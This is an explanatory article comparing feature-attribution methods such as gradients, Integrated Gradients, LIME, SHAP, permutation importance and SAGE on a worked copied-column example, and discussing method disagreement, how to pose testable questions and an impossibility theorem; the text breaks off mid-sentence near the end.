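# Which questions feature-attribution methods can answer

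## What feature-attribution methods compute

Feature-attribution methods give each input of a machine-learning model a score for its part in what the model does. Local scores describe a single prediction, such as the refusal of one loan application, while global scores describe the model's behaviour or accuracy over a whole dataset. Data scientists use both kinds to look for faults in their data, check whether a model depends on something it should not, and decide which measurements are worth collecting. All of these methods return one number per input, so their results look alike even though the numbers measure very different things.

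### Models, features and losses

A model is a function that takes numbers as input and returns a number. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, age and existing debt and return the probability that the applicant will default on a loan. Each input is a feature, and the output is the prediction. The target is the fact the bank wants to predict, which here is whether the applicant actually defaults.

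To train a model, an engineer collects past cases with known targets and has a computer adjust the model's internal settings until the predictions are close to the targets. The loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets further from its target. A common choice is squared error, the square of the difference between prediction and target. If the bank's model returns 0.8 for an applicant who defaulted (target 1), the squared error is 0.04. The model's error on a dataset is its average loss over the cases in that dataset.

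Here $f$ is the model, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ holds the $d$ feature values of one case, and $f(x)$ is the prediction. Capital letters such as $X_1$ and $Y$ stand for a feature and the target as they vary from case to case, and $E[\cdot]$ is an average over cases.

Every method can be applied to one small example. Two columns of a table hold the same yes/no record. $X_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and $X_2$ is an exact copy of it. The target is $X_1$. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores the second column and never makes an error. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) used these two features and this model to compare two versions of one method. The target is added here so that the accuracy-based methods can run on the same example. Local methods explain the record $(1, 1)$, for which the model returns 1.

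### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The simplest local score is the gradient, the slope of the prediction with respect to one feature:

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The $i$-th component of the gradient is the rate at which the prediction changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. At $(1,1)$ the gradient of the example model is $(1, 0)$, so the output changes at the same rate as the first feature and does not change with the second.

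Gradients can miss a feature's effect where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the feature no credit, even though setting the feature to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

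Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features (for images they suggest an all-black picture). The method walks in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the slopes on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\bigl(p(t)\bigr)\, dt, \qquad p(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $p(t)$ is the point reached after a fraction $t$ of the walk, and $\partial_i f$ is the slope with respect to feature $i$ at that point. The score is the feature's change from baseline to input times its average slope along the walk. In the flat example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the walk and 0 for the second, so the average slope is one half. The feature changes by 2, so its score is 1, which is the whole change in the output.

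The scores always account for the whole change in this way, a property that Sundararajan and his co-authors call completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Completeness means that the scores sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, so each score can be read as a share of that difference. It doesn't determine how the difference is divided among the features, and the next section covers an impossibility theorem that limits what completeness can guarantee. For the copied-feature record, the scores are $(1, 0)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$. With the average record $(0.5, 0.5)$ as the baseline, they are $(0.5, 0)$, because the difference is half as large.

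### LIME and SHAP

Many models have no useful gradient. The output of an ensemble of decision trees, for instance, changes in jumps. LIME and SHAP instead run the model on altered inputs and record the output, so they work on any model that an analyst can run.

LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It generates variants of one input by switching features off, collects the model's outputs, and fits a simple model $g$ to them, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original:

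$$\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi_{x}) + \Omega(g), \qquad g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ keeps its value and 0 if it is off, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness, $L$ is the misfit between $g$ and $f$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complicated $g$. The scores $\phi_i$ are the coefficients of the best linear approximation of the model near this one case. The user chooses what "off" means. It can mean removing a word from a text, or replacing a patch of an image with the average colour of its neighbours.

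If "off" means 0 in the copied-feature example, the output equals $z_1$ and LIME returns $(1, 0)$, apart from the small effect of the penalty. If the variants instead include only records that can really occur, the two columns always switch together, and any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit perfectly. A penalty on the squares of the coefficients would then bring each one close to one half.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's joint earnings fairly among its members, and SHAP applies his rule with features as the members and the prediction as the earnings. It first needs a value function $v(S)$, a rule for what the model outputs when only the features in the set $S$ count as known. The score of feature $i$ is then

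$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The formula looks worse than it is. Reveal the features one at a time in a random order, note how far the output moves when feature $i$ arrives, and average that movement over all possible orders. The scores add up to $f(x) - E[f(X)]$, so SHAP is complete too, with the average prediction as its baseline. Exact computation needs the value of every subset, $2^d$ of them, and software for general models therefore samples.

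Lundberg and Lee proved that, among scores of the additive form that LIME also uses, Shapley values are the only ones with three properties. They are complete. A feature that is absent scores zero. And if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same, whatever else is present, its score does not fall. The two authors also showed that LIME's own regression returns Shapley values once the penalty goes and each variant with $|z|$ features switched on gets the weight

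$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

This version is Kernel SHAP. The uniqueness theorem doesn't settle which scores to use, because it assumes a particular value function and there is more than one possible choice.

### Marginal and conditional value functions

A model that expects five numbers will not run on three. Somebody has to decide how to fill in the other two, and SHAP has two main ways of doing it:

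$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The marginal version keeps the known values $x_S$ and draws the unknown features $X_{\bar S}$ from the whole population. The conditional version draws them only from cases that match the known values. Much of the literature calls the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational." The two versions give the same result when the features are independent.

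In the copied-feature example, the features are as dependent as they can be. When neither feature is known, both versions give the average prediction, 0.5, and when $X_1 = 1$ is known, both give 1. They differ when only $X_2 = 1$ is known. The marginal version still draws $X_1$ from the whole population, so it gives 0.5 on average. The conditional version uses only records where $X_2 = 1$, and since $X_1$ is also 1 in all of them, it gives 1. Each feature's score is its average effect on the output over the two possible orders of adding the features. Under the marginal version, adding $X_1$ changes the output by 0.5 in either order and adding $X_2$ never changes it, so the scores are $(0.5, 0)$. Under the conditional version, the feature added first changes the output by 0.5 and the second changes nothing, so the scores are $(0.25, 0.25)$. Both pairs add up to 0.5, the prediction minus the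 average prediction, so both satisfy completeness.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and approximated it with the marginal one by assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argued on causal grounds that the marginal version is the right quantity. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the features in the world. To find the effect of setting one input, an analyst should set it and let the others vary as they usually do. Conditioning on that input also shifts the others, which mixes their effects into the score. On this view, the conditional score of 0.25 for $X_2$ is a mistake, because changing $X_2$ could never change the output.

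Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same behaviour on real data. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features. Conditional SHAP also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. If no other patient in the data shares any of a patient's feature values, conditioning on any one feature leaves only that patient, and all features get equal scores. Adding even a tiny amount of noise to the data causes this. Smoothing helps, but then the scores depend on how much smoothing the analyst chose.

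The marginal version also has a weakness, because it runs the model on records that cannot exist, such as $(1, 0)$ in the example. A second model, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, gives the same output as $f = x_1$ on every record that can occur, but its marginal scores at $(1,1)$ are $(0.25, 0.25)$ instead of $(0.5, 0)$. The difference comes entirely from the two models' outputs on impossible records. The conditional scores are the same for both models. Whether an analyst should care depends on whether impossible records might one day turn up, for example through a fault in one of the two databases.

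Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither marginal nor conditional SHAP is right in general. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people in an American health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Marginal SHAP assigned no attribution to body mass index, while conditional SHAP assigned it some because it correlates with features the model uses. An attribution of this kind is useless to a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change, but it may be what a researcher wants when looking for genes that influence a drug response.

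Chen and colleagues tested both situations, and the gene test is more informative than the loan test. In the loan test, they ranked each applicant's features by score and set them one after another to the population average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster under the marginal ranking than under the conditional one. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the marginal score $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ is exactly the change produced by setting feature $i$ to its average. The outcome of the gene test was less certain in advance. They took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and discard the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than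 the marginal ranking did. When they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, the model itself spread weight among correlated features, so changing the model can partly substitute for changing the value function.

### Permutation, retraining and SAGE

Global scores use the target and the loss, so they measure how a feature affects the model's accuracy rather than its output.

Permutation importance shuffles one column of the data, so that each case gets some other case's value, and runs the same model again:

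$$\mathrm{PI}_i = E\bigl[\ell(f(X^{(i)}), Y)\bigr] - E\bigl[\ell(f(X), Y)\bigr]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $X^{(i)}$ is the data with column $i$ shuffled. The result is the rise in a fixed model's error when feature $i$ turns to noise. Shuffling the first column in the example gives half of the records a wrong value, each with a squared error of 1, so the average error rises from 0 to 0.5. Shuffling the second column changes nothing.

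Drop-and-retrain importance, also known as LOCO (for "leave one covariate out"), deletes the column and trains a new model $f_i$ on the rest:

$$\mathrm{DR}_i = E\bigl[\ell(f_i(X_{N \setminus \{i\}}), Y)\bigr] - E\bigl[\ell(f(X), Y)\bigr]$$

Retraining a model without a feature measures how much accuracy the model loses without it. In the example, both columns score 0 because a model retrained without one can use the other equally well. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, count this as a defect, since two perfectly correlated features that predict well would both look unimportant. It is a defect only for ranking features by the information they hold. The score is still correct for deciding whether one column can be removed. If both are removed, the best possible model always guesses 0.5 and has an error of 0.25,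 even though the two scores sum to 0.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) also distinguishes between a fixed model and a retrained one. It separately defines how much one model relies on a feature, how much a training algorithm relies on it, and the range of reliance across all models that predict well. The copied columns show why the range matters. Any model of the form $a x_1 + (1-a) x_2$ predicts perfectly here, and shuffling the first column raises its error by $a^2/2$. Perfect models with $a$ between 0 and 1 can therefore have any permutation score for $X_1$ from 0 to 0.5.

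SAGE, the method that Covert and colleagues propose, applies Shapley's rule to accuracy. Its value function is the reduction in loss that a set of features brings, compared with always giving the average prediction:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - E\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr], \qquad f_S(x_S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

The Shapley formula above turns $v$ into one score per feature, and the scores add up to the total reduction in loss. In the example, the average prediction has a loss of 0.25. Either column alone removes all of it, so each gets a score of 0.125. Identical columns always get equal scores under this definition.

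The conditional average is hard to estimate in practice, so the sampling algorithm of Covert and colleagues fills in missing features from the marginal distribution. They acknowledge that the scores then reflect less of the information in a feature and more of the model's mechanism. For the copied columns, the scores become $(0.25, 0)$, which reflects only the mechanism. SAGE still gives $X_1$ a score of 0.25 while permutation importance gives it 0.5, although both use the same fixed model, loss and population. SAGE averages the model's outputs before it computes the loss, so its prediction without $X_1$ is always 0.5, which is off by a half. Permutation importance computes the loss separately for each shuffled value, and the resulting prediction is entirely wrong half of the time.

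An analyst can also test how well each feature predicts on its own, without using the full model. Both columns then score 0.25. This takes little compute, but it misses features that help only in combination with others, such as suppressor variables, which improve a prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

### One model, eight sets of scores

The table collects the results for the copied columns. All of them are exact. No sampling error or faulty software enters anywhere.

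| Method | Score of $X_1$ | Score of $X_2$ | Question that the scores answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (1,1) | 1 | 0 | How fast does the output move if one entry changes slightly and the other stays? |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0,0) | 1 | 0 | How does the gap between this prediction and the prediction for (0,0) divide between the entries? |
| LIME, "off" means 0 | 1 | 0 | Which linear rule best imitates the model around this record? |
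| Marginal SHAP at (1,1) | 0.5 | 0 | Which entries, when set, move the output from its average to this prediction? |
| Conditional SHAP at (1,1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | How much does learning each entry change the expected output? |
| Permutation importance | 0.5 | 0 | How much worse does this model get if the column turns to noise? |
| Drop-and-retrain importance | 0 | 0 | How much worse is a new model without the column? |
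| SAGE, conditional | 0.125 | 0.125 | How does the model's predictive power divide over the information in the columns? |

Suppose the first department warns that its database may start to deliver garbage next week, while the model is in service. Permutation importance gives the expected damage, 0.5, and the zero from drop-and-retrain would be dangerously misleading. If the department instead plans to close its database next year, leaving time to train a new model, the zero is the right figure, and relying on the 0.5 would lead the organisation to pay for a column it does not need. An auditor who must certify that the model does not use the second column in its calculation can rely on the zero from marginal SHAP, because this model is simple enough to check by reading it. Relying on the 0.25 from conditional SHAP would lead the auditor to look for a dependence that does not exist. But the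 0.25 is the relevant figure if the concern is that somebody who sees only the second column could work out the model's output, a risk that the zero from marginal SHAP does not reflect.

### The choices that fix a score

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of local methods, traces their differences to five choices: the value function, the reference, the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. The last four can matter as much as the value function, which is discussed above.

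The reference is the input or distribution that the prediction is compared with. Sarpong and Commey use the model $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$. From a baseline of $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives one half to each feature. From a baseline of $(1,0)$, it gives everything to $x_2$, the only feature that differs. Because the method multiplies by each feature's difference from the baseline, a black pixel in an image scores zero against a black baseline, even if the model responds to its blackness.

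The path is the route from reference to input. Every smooth path between the same two points gives the same total, but different paths may divide it differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. On the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller and gets the full score of 1. Shapley's rule changes one feature at a time, along the edges of the rectangle, and gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two results somewhat subjective.

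The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs a method uses. It matters most for LIME and for occlusion, which covers parts of an image and measures how the output changes. LIME's scores on the copied columns shifted from $(1, 0)$ to roughly equal halves only because this distribution changed. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of models that detect floods in radar images, describes occlusion scores that change with the occlusion settings.

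A conservation rule belongs to methods that work backwards through a neural network, a model made of successive layers of simple units. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the prediction as a quantity of "relevance" at the output and hands it back one layer at a time, under the condition that every layer holds the same total:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(\ell)} = \sum_j R_j^{(\ell+1)}$$

where $R_i^{(\ell)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $\ell$. DeepLIFT does the same with differences from a reference input. For the copied-feature model, a network with a single weight of 1 on the first column, relevance propagation returns $(1, 0)$. In larger networks the results can depend on the wiring: Sundararajan and colleagues point out that under both methods two networks that compute the same function can get different scores.

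Global scores need further decisions, at the least which loss to use and whether to retrain.

### Disagreement between methods

Practitioners ran into these differences before most of them knew the cause. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 of 25 data scientists said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The same study ran six local methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced rankings that were negatively correlated for some defendants. On news text, the share of top features that two methods placed at the same rank was mostly below 0.1. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely over image patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over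 noisy copies of the input) had a correlation of 0.001 over pixels.

Model complexity may partly explain the disagreement, as Krishna and colleagues suggested, by making the true explanation harder to reach, so that methods miss it in different ways. But the copied-feature model is linear, has two inputs and makes no errors, and its exact scores still conflict. The pattern of agreement in their results on the defendants' records also fits the methods' formulas. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and both compute slopes. Integrated Gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, and both compute slopes times distances. Agreement across these two pairs was poor.

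Later work took two directions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets engineers control the amount of disagreement while they train a model. This may spare users some confusion, but it changes the model and leaves open which question the user had. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) addresses the causes of disagreement. If two methods both score a single prediction or both score the model's overall behaviour, and both score single features or both score groups, their results can differ for only two reasons: how they fill in missing features that depend on others, and how they divide up interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The paper's example includes the term $3X_1X_2$, where $X_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The effect of $X_1$ on its own averages out to zero, but with $X_2$ known it is $3x_1x_2$. If the data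 are split by the value of $X_2$, the two calculations agree, giving $3x_1$ where $X_2$ is 1 and $-3x_1$ where it is −1.

GRANITE searches for such splits automatically. For interactions, the resulting agreement is easy to accept because the split reveals something true about the model. For dependent features, the split can produce agreement by changing the reference, and therefore the question being answered. For example, splitting the copied-feature data by the value of $X_2$ leaves no variation within either half. The average prediction among records with a 1 is 1, the same as each record's own prediction, so marginal and conditional SHAP both give every feature a score of zero.

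Even with a single method, scores can differ between models that make the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of such models across 20 datasets and found that 76.8% of the pairs differed in at least one of their three highest-scoring features. For pairs of one tree-based and one linear model, the figure was 87.6%. In the copied-columns example, a model that uses the second column, $f = x_2$, is as accurate as the original on every record, but its gradient, marginal SHAP and permutation scores are swapped between the two columns. The scores describe the model that training produced, and a different training run could have produced the other one.

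## How to state a question so that an attribution can be tested against it

The eight sets of scores for the copied columns were all correct, so an analyst who asks only whether a column is "important" can get almost any answer and can't check it. To test a score, the analyst needs a question specific enough that some possible result would count as wrong.

### Purposes claimed for attribution

*Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists four purposes for which researchers have recommended these methods. A doctor compares the high-scoring symptoms with medical knowledge to decide whether to trust a diagnosis. An engineer looks for a flaw in the data, such as a watermark that happens to accompany one label. A scientist looks for unknown associations, for example between a disease and a combination of genes. A rejected loan applicant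 looks for something to change.

Haufe and colleagues argue that popular methods serve none of these purposes reliably, partly because suppressor variables can score highly despite having no relation to the target. They blame the practice of inventing an algorithm first and looking for uses afterwards. The inventors of LIME, for example, never defined which features it should highlight, so "the method defines the problem it solves". Haufe and colleagues want researchers to first turn what users need to know into a formal problem, then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers.

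Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) make a similar demand in *Position*. They used a language model to answer yes/no questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. These figures are rough, since the researchers checked only 25 answers and agreed with 88% of them. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 24 of whom had used feature attribution, with 16 different techniques between them. About half of the 34 had picked a method because it was easy to implement, and 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

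Yet 26 of the 34 respondents also said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues give two reasons to be cautious about taking this as evidence that the tools work well enough without definitions. People who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and an earlier study found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. Moshkovitz and colleagues also answer the objection that deep learning succeeded long before anybody had a theory of it. They argue that deep learning researchers could measure progress by accuracy, while explanation research has no such measure. That seems right for attribution, where correct scores can contradict each other and no accuracy figure can be used to choose between them.

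### The five parts of a usable question

A usable question specifies its object, the cases it covers, the change it compares, the quantity it measures and the decision that depends on the answer.

A question can be about the model, the training data, the training procedure or the world. For the bank's loan model and its income feature, a question about the model is whether it returns a lower risk when income is higher, which an analyst can settle by running the model. A question about the training data is whether a clerk typed monthly incomes into a column meant for annual ones. A question about the training procedure is whether a model trained without income would predict worse. A question about the world is whether a pay rise makes people less likely to default, and no calculation on the model alone can settle it.

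The question may cover one case or many. An average over many cases can hide effects that cancel. For example, in the term $3X_1X_2$ from the previous section, the effect of $X_1$ is large in every case but averages to zero.

The change defines which two cases the analyst compares. The analyst might raise income by 1,000 euros, replace it with the income of a random other applicant, or remove it from the table. The analyst also has to decide whether the other features stay fixed or change with income, because people with higher incomes usually have higher savings too.

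The quantity in the question might be the model's output, its error, or the number of decisions that change. One can change without another. If a bank refuses every applicant with a predicted risk above 0.2, lowering an applicant's risk from 0.5 to 0.3 changes the output a lot but doesn't change the decision.

The decision determines how large a difference matters and which mistake is worse. A bank that wrongly keeps a useless column pays for some data, but a hospital that wrongly trusts a faulty model may harm patients, so the hospital should accept more false alarms.

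The table restates four common questions in this form. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not where the model will be used. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that decisions cannot lawfully or fairly depend on.

| Question as usually asked | Object | Cases | Change compared | Quantity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
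| Is the data pipeline broken? | Training data | All records | A feature as recorded, against what was known at the time of prediction | Share of records that differ; accuracy lost after correction | Repair the pipeline or release the model |
| Does the model rely on a spurious correlation? | Model | Cases from the place of use | The suspected cue present or absent, all else equal | Change in output and in error | Deploy, or collect new data and retrain |
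| Is the model biased? | Model | All applicants | One group against another, or the protected attribute changed and the rest fixed | Gap in approval rates, or change in output | Approve, change or withdraw the model |
| Should the model include this feature? | Training procedure | New cases | Training with the feature or without it | Difference in error | Collect the feature or drop it |

Even in this form, some rows contain more than one question. The row on bias contains two, which can have opposite answers. A model that never receives an applicant's sex doesn't respond to it, but may still approve fewer women. The row on the pipeline covers only one kind of fault, a label leak, where a feature contains the answer the model is meant to predict. A column with mixed units, for example, would need its own restatement.

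### Recourse

Recourse is a change that a person can make to get a different decision from a model. Haufe and colleagues separate three conditions that people often confuse: the person can make the change, the change would alter the model's output, and the change would alter the real outcome. Being younger might meet only the second condition. In intensive care the third matters most, because a doctor changes a patient's medication to help the patient recover, and a lower predicted risk of death is no use if the patient doesn't.

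Features that depend on each other complicate even the second condition. If an applicant cannot raise their income without working longer hours, and the model also uses hours, then the effect of income alone is the effect of a change the applicant cannot make. Haufe and colleagues cite work showing that correct recourse is possible when features are independent.

### Direct and suggestive answers

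A method gives a direct answer if it computes the quantity specified in the question, apart from estimation error. It gives a suggestive answer if its score is relevant to the question only under further assumptions, so the analyst needs a second test. "Direct" and "suggestive" are working terms in this reference, not established ones.

Whether an attribution answers a question directly depends on the question as well as the method. Permutation importance directly measures how much worse a model performs when a column turns to noise. It only suggests whether to drop the column and retrain, because another column may hold the same information, as the copied columns do. Testing that second question requires retraining the model without the column.

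Suggestive answers are useful when the second test takes a lot of computation. An engineer whose model uses 1,000 columns may not be able to retrain it once for each column left out, but can start with the 20 lowest-scoring columns. But the other 980 never get the second test, so any misleading scores among them go undetected.

### A question as two sets of models

A suggestive answer may carry no information about the question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this can happen with SHAP and Integrated Gradients when the question is how a model behaves near one input.

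A question can be stated as two sets of models, $F_0$ and $F_1$, that the user must tell apart. For recourse, $F_0$ contains the models whose output is higher on average when the feature rises by up to $\delta$ than when it falls by up to $\delta$, and $F_1$ contains the rest. For a spurious feature, $F_0$ contains the models whose output stays constant as the feature rises by up to $\delta$, and $F_1$ contains those whose output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in that range. The user sees only the scores $\Phi(f)$ and applies a rule $h$ to them, which gives the probability of answering "$F_1$".

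In medicine, sensitivity is how often a test detects a condition that is present, and specificity is how often it correctly reports that the condition is absent. Bilodeau and colleagues use the worst case of each:

$$\mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in F_1} h(\Phi(f)), \qquad \mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in F_0} \bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f))\bigr]$$

Here $\inf$ is the lowest value over all models in the set. A user who ignores the scores and answers "$F_1$" with fixed probability $\tau$ has sensitivity $\tau$ and specificity $1-\tau$. These add up to 1, which is what "random guessing" means in the paper.

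### The impossibility theorem

The theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear, in the paper's sense, if it treats a sum of separate one-feature functions one function at a time, so that each feature's score depends only on its own function. For every complete and linear method and every rule $h$,

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h)$$

No way of reading the scores has a better worst case than guessing. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

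- The feature can take values on both sides of the neighbourhood under study, and the baseline puts some weight on values outside it. One training case outside the neighbourhood is enough.
- The class of possible models is rich. It must contain models that have the behaviour in question inside the neighbourhood and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

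A small example shows why the theorem holds. A bank's model returns an approval score, and an applicant earns 50,000 euros. The baseline is an income of zero. Three possible models depend only on income, with straight lines between the values shown and a constant output above 60,000:

| Model | Output at 0 | at 40,000 | at 50,000 | at 60,000 | Attribution score of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
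| Rising | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Flat | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Falling | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Completeness and linearity require income to receive the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction, which is $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ in all three models. An applicant who wants to know whether a somewhat higher income would help therefore sees the same score whether it would help, hurt or do nothing. Suppose the applicant uses a rule that answers "it would not help" with probability $q$ when the score is 0.3. The rule is right about the falling model with probability $q$ and about the rising model with probability $1-q$, so its sensitivity and specificity cannot add up to more than 1.

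In the general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues likewise take any behaviour inside the neighbourhood and any desired score, then change the model outside the neighbourhood until the prediction minus the average baseline prediction equals that score. Any score can therefore occur with any local behaviour. We cannot infer from a positive score that raising the feature raises the output, or from a score of zero that the feature has no effect. A study of entry rules for clinical trials nevertheless interpreted scores near zero as showing no effect.

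Limiting how steep a model may be does not help. None of the three models above changes by more than 0.01 per 1,000 euros.

The gradient does separate them, with slopes of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 per 1,000 euros. Bilodeau and colleagues claim more generally that the gradient answers such questions perfectly if the neighbourhood is small enough, while complete and linear methods still fail there. But in their proof, they choose the size of the neighbourhood after the model. No single size works for every differentiable model, because a model can be level at exactly 50,000 and climb sharply just above it. The gradient's advantage therefore holds for a given model and a small enough change, but it isn't a worst-case guarantee over a rich class of models.

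A worst case might also be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues examined a simple class of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They asked how often the sign of a complete and linear score at $x = 1$ differs from the sign of the slope. They report that the signs differ in at least a quarter of models for baselines in which $X^n$ averages between one half and 1. Their proof also requires that $X$ average zero under the baseline, a condition missing from their stated result. Without it, the signs can differ much less often. With a constant baseline of about 0.77 and $n = 2$, they differ in only about 2% of models.

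### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which the marginal SHAP score is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. If an applicant's income differs from the average, anyone who knows both values can recover $\beta_i$ exactly by dividing the score by the difference between them. The theorem also does not cover yes/no features, such as an applicant's sex recorded in two categories, because the proof requires a continuous range of values, or at least more than a few.

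The result doesn't cover conditional SHAP either, because conditional SHAP isn't linear in the paper's sense. It attributed 0.25 to a copied column that the model ignores, which a linear method could not do. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but say the proof would need a different technique.

The theorem also covers only questions about the model's behaviour near a single input, asked by a user who has only the scores at that input. It doesn't apply to the question of how a prediction's distance from the average divides among the features under Shapley's rule, which SHAP answers by definition. Nor does it apply to a user who computes scores at two incomes, say 50,000 and 60,000. By completeness, the difference between the two total scores equals the change in the model's output, because the baseline cancels. But the user could find that change by running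 the model at both incomes, without computing any scores.

Sarpong and Commey instead describe the theorem as a clash between axioms. They say that no method can combine linearity, completeness and "a faithfulness-style criterion", so disagreement between methods is unavoidable. The clash they describe is close to the theorem if that criterion means beating random guessing on local behaviour, but it doesn't follow that methods must disagree. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both linearity and completeness, and on the models built for the proof, all methods that do so return the same uninformative score for the feature when given the same baseline.

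### Experiments with trained networks

A class of models can contain awkward cases that training never produces, so the scores might still work on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training networks on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone. The other three contained images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects.

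For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starting points and drew 20 test cases. They changed one numerical feature at a time, or one of ten sampled pixels, to 20 evenly spaced values within 10% of its range on either side of its original value. The networks' outputs at these values gave the true answers. For recourse, the question was whether the output was higher on average when the feature was above its original value than when it was below. For spurious features, the question was whether the output varied more than in 80% of the same trials on 100 other cases. The researchers tried to predict these answers from the attribution scores, answering yes whenever a score exceeded a threshold, and repeated this for 40 thresholds. For spurious features, they used the absolute value of the score.

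SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every combination. On the tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better but failed in many cases. On images, every method performed close to random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for the slope at one point to stay about the same over some distance.

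The recourse result probably also has a simpler cause. Even in a linear model where more income always helps, the SHAP score $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ is negative for everybody who earns less than the average. Reading a negative score as "more income would hurt" is therefore wrong for all of them. This would also explain why Integrated Gradients did worse with the average as its baseline than with each feature's minimum. No value lies below the minimum, so with that baseline the sign of the score in a linear model always matches the sign of $\beta_i$.

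The experiment is still a fair test of how scores are used in practice, because Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that uses them this way. It is weaker evidence that trained networks resemble the models in the proof, because the same rule would fail on a straight line.

### Running the model instead

In the loan example, one more run of the model settles the matter. With income set to 60,000, it returns 0.6, 0.5 or 0.4. Bilodeau and colleagues turn this idea into a test with a guarantee. They measure the output relative to its value at the original input, which therefore counts as zero, and assume that the model's slope never exceeds a known limit $L$. The user runs the model at $n$ random points in the neighbourhood and concludes that it is sensitive to the feature if any output is above zero. The test never raises a false alarm on a model that doesn't respond, and for one feature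 they give its sensitivity as

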